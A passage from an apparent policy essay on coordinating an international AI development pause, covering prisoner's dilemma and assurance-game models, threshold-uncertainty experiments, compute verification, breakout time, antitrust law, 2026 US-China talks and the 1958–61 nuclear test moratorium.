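If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would stop.

In an assurance game, racing alone is worth less than stopping together:

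| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to stop if B stops, but still prefers to race if B races. On these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to stop. Good inspections might be enough to sustain such an agreement, whereas an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties.

Whether two governments face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a government values a world it leads at 100, a world it shares with its rival at 75, and both a catastrophe and a world led by the rival at 0. It thinks a joint halt still carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, so the halt is worth about 71. If it puts the risk of catastrophe from racing while its rival halts below about 29%, it prefers to race and is in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 29%, it prefers to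 halt if its rival does and is in an assurance game. If it valued the shared world at only 50, perhaps because it distrusted its rival, the dividing line would be about 53%.

President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, fits the prisoner's dilemma. People at MIRI don't think anyone would win, because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone.

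Two governments can also face different incentives because they disagree about the risk. With the values above, a government that put the risk at 40% would stop if its rival did, but one that put it at 10% would race even if its rival stopped. Inspections would not solve this. To stop, the less worried government would need to face a penalty for racing or see evidence that raised its estimate of the risk.

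### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

A shared threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because nobody gains by causing a disaster that harms everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how well this works in a laboratory game, which 400 students in Germany played in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6.

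The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. When they knew the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one person had contributed far less than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. The students knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and that a computerised spinning wheel would choose the number after they had paid. None of the ten groups bought enough chips to be safe. Nine were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth still had a 93% chance of it.

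With a range 100 chips wide, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays €0.05, so an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20. The group gains €2, so everyone wants the others to buy it. With a range only 10 chips wide, each chip lowers the chance by ten points and returns €1.55 to its buyer, so it is worth buying as long as the others do their part. Buyers break even when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

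*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ranges of different widths.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
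| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation returned only when the players knew the threshold to within about 3% either way, and even then it was patchy. At 7% either way, no group was safe. AI tests are much less precise. The upper bound of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than 12 times the lower bound, and that range doesn't include uncertainty about what level of ability is dangerous.

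More evidence may arrive as AI approaches the threshold, but perhaps too late to help much. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game over ten rounds with groups of six. Some groups began with a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240, and learned halfway through that the range was narrower. A warning that narrowed the range to within 10% of the true average helped them cooperate, though not reliably, while one that narrowed it to within 30% didn't help. Even a vague threshold seems better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people contributed more when they knew a threshold existed somewhere.

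These experiments probably show that people contribute less, and break more pledges, when they can hope that the danger lies a little further off. The exact percentages don't carry over to AI. The break-even range grows with the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the range would have been about 158 chips wide, and the theory would have predicted cooperation even when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that expected human extinction could therefore cooperate around a very vague threshold. But the students knew from the rules that the catastrophe was real, while governments disagree about whether the danger from AI is.

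The games were also modelled on climate change, where countries' efforts add up and a generous group can make up for one selfish member. In AI, a single developer could cause the catastrophe however careful the others were. A country might also gain an advantage over others by racing, whereas no student gained one by contributing less. On the other hand, the students were anonymous and made only one decision in the ten-player games, while the United States and China deal with each other constantly and could inspect each other's data centres.

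Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that negotiators should not rely on fear of an uncertain threshold. Their example of a better method is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. If the lost trade costs a country more than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as others do. For AI, the obvious equivalent is restricting access to advanced chips, but this works only on countries that still need to buy them.

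### The leader has to stop first

Suppose two countries agree to stop at the same capability threshold, and the leader reaches it in January, six months ahead of the follower. The leader stops, while the follower can legally continue until July. By then the leader has given up its whole advantage in return for a promise that the follower has never had to keep. If everyone had to stop in January instead, the follower would object that the halt made the leader's advantage permanent.

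Negotiators could make a pause seem fair by letting the follower catch up to the leader before both stop. But this would leave two countries close to the danger threshold instead of one. It would also give the follower a reason to delay the negotiations until it has caught up.

The leader can pause alone only as long as its lead lasts. In the August estimate described earlier, the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months, or about a year if American development stopped. But Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models were by some measures just as capable as American ones and often cheaper. Among American companies, a lead is rarely more than a few months.

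If a safeguard takes nine months to build and the lead is four to eight months, a rival overtakes the leader one to five months before the safeguard is finished. With a lead of a year, the leader finishes it with three months to spare. Neither lead is long enough for a safeguard that takes two years. This is why Lifland, who thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, concludes that they probably require an agreement with China.

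Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. A leader that stopped releasing models and protected the ones it had could therefore wait somewhat longer than its lead in months suggests.

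Freely downloadable models also limit how long a pause could work. An estimate from September 2026 put them six to eight months behind the best closed models. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights, so a ban on a particular ability stops working when a downloadable model acquires it. By that estimate, downloadable models would catch up little more than half a year after the leading companies halted, unless the halt also covered developers who publish their weights.

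Chips give the United States a longer lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chips were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had a reason to say so, since he was defending the administration's export controls. If he is right, the United States could restart faster than China after a joint halt, which should make Washington less afraid of a halt but also make it less attractive to Beijing.

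### What inspectors could and could not see

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law applies, would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days, assuming they run at 40% of their maximum speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment would use roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and power companies know who their largest customers are.

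Inspectors could also count the chips as factories make them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes only about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on one German company, Carl Zeiss, for the machines' optics. Uranium centrifuges, by comparison, use parts that Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers can all provide. But millions of AI chips already exist, and no government has a complete record of where they are.

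Counting chips does not show what people use them for. The same data centre can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to its records or equipment, and that access could also expose the owner's secrets.

Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, because someone can send one in an email. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need 10^24 in about four years. That training run would take 100 days on 290 chips, which could fit in an ordinary server room. A limit on training compute therefore gets weaker each year unless governments keep lowering it or stop the research.

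The November 2025 version of the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI would ban training above 10^24 operations and require developers to declare smaller runs down to 10^22. These limits are far below what was used to train today's leading models, though people could keep using existing models. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to register them and move them to monitored sites. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, so one small unregistered cluster would be of little use to someone trying to break the ban.

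The treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to enforce. This ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. It relies on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblower protections, and a government could probably hide a small team of researchers for some time. Chip limits would at least restrict the experiments that the team could run.

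### Setting limits by breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. A limit of this kind works if

breakout time > time to detect cheating + time to respond

If inspectors needed three months to notice a violation and governments needed six months to act on it, a breakout time of one year would leave three months to spare.

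A proposal published shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, applies this to AI. It would set the limit far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The wide margin is meant to cover mistakes, because an estimated three years might turn out to be one, and an estimated one year might turn out to be four months.

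A limit on AI needs a wider safety margin than a limit on uranium because a better model helps to build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enrichment of the other half. An AI system 80% of the way to the dangerous level might be harmless in itself, but it could speed up the remaining work so much that nobody would catch a violation in time.

Limiting a cheat's chips considerably reduces the safety margin needed. If a cheat could double capability every 3.6 months, the current pace, a two-year breakout time would require keeping permitted AI about 100 times below the dangerous level. If a chip shortage slowed the cheat to a quarter of that pace, a factor of about 3 would be enough. On the square-root assumption used earlier, slowing it that much would require limiting it to a sixteenth of the computing power.

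The proposal's own figures show how difficult its target has become. It estimated that AI was one to two years from fully automating AI research at the current pace. Because the best existing models already left too little time, it suggested deleting the weights of some of them, including GPT-6. But deletion can set developers back only as far as the best downloadable model. On the September estimate, that would add six to eight months, for a total of 18 to 32 months. The low end is under two years and the high end is under three, so governments would also have to limit chips.

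The permitted level would also have to change. If someone published a much more efficient way to train models, the overseers might order companies to delete their newest models and go back to older ones. This is logical, but companies and governments would hate it and argue about every reduction.

Breakout time also only gives governments a chance to respond, and an agreement can fail even when its monitoring works. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

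### What antitrust law allows

American companies could not simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements between competitors to limit output are among the clearest violations. *Coordinated Pausing* identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle to its scheme.

AI companies that agree to stop for safety reasons may still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar claim if they agreed to stop because racing was unsafe. They might do better with narrower agreements, for example on common safety tests,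 because courts can weigh the benefits of a shared standard against its effect on competition.

Each company can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. Companies can also jointly ask the government for a law, because American courts protect joint lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that developers could avoid some of the legal problems if a third party, such as a shared auditor or a regulator, told them about a dangerous model. However, courts can still find an illegal agreement when competitors coordinate through someone else.

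The US government can remove most of the antitrust difficulty. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to let makers of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic with protection from antitrust claims. It could also require the slowdown by law, so that companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to companies organising a halt privately, but it gives a government that wants a halt little reason not to arrange one.

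### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After the visit, both governments published a list of results. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

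The American list contains the same two items. It also records an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, although the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither list mentions a threshold, inspections or a limit on training.

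Other points did not go beyond statements. In Washington, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Before the next meeting (in Shenzhen on 19 November), Bessent described a dialogue that would share testing methods and create the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help with a joint halt, because two countries that measure danger differently will disagree about whether they have reached the threshold.

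Trump and Xi discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI at their Shenzhen meeting. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

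Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if both countries kept the agreement, it would restrict how their armed forces use AI, not how capable their companies make it.

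Chinese officials have been hostile to the American calls for pacing. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Amodei's essay of 12 September. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China.

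Beijing had some grounds for suspicion about Amodei's plan. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay calling for a slower industry also urged the US government to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. To China, this looks like a proposal to freeze the race while the United States is ahead. Amodei also wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, which conflicts with his request for chip controls. The controls lengthen the American lead, so the United States can pause alone for longer without falling behind, but they also make China less likely to trust an American offer to stop.

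The US government did much the same in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own. If China succeeds, the United States will lose a reward it could offer for joining an agreement and an easy way to count China's chips.

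None of this shows that China would refuse a fair agreement. Castillo and Chan reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in September, but analysts in the article valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

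### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at almost the same time without a treaty. In March the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the others did. The United States was about to begin its own series and went ahead with it. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions above about five kilotons. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a treaty would begin.

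Announcing the start date of the 1958 nuclear test moratorium in advance set off a rush of tests. The United States carried out 37 in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, after the talks had started. Then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing for almost three years.

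The treaty talks stalled over verification. New American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and one physicist calculated that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a huge cavern. The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections to allow. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

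At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It had clearly been preparing in secret. In just over two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

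If the start date of an AI halt were announced in advance, companies would have the same reason to rush, and could start their largest training runs before the deadline. Governments could prevent some of this by applying the limit to runs already under way. Like the Soviet Union during the nuclear testing moratorium, a country could also use the halt to prepare to restart. It could buy chips and improve its algorithms. AI training would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing in one important respect, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and spreads radioactive dust, while a training run leaves far fewer traces outside its data centre.

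The moratorium still helped the negotiators. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions without inspectors. They could not agree how to verify a ban on underground tests, so they left those out of the treaty and continued them for decades.
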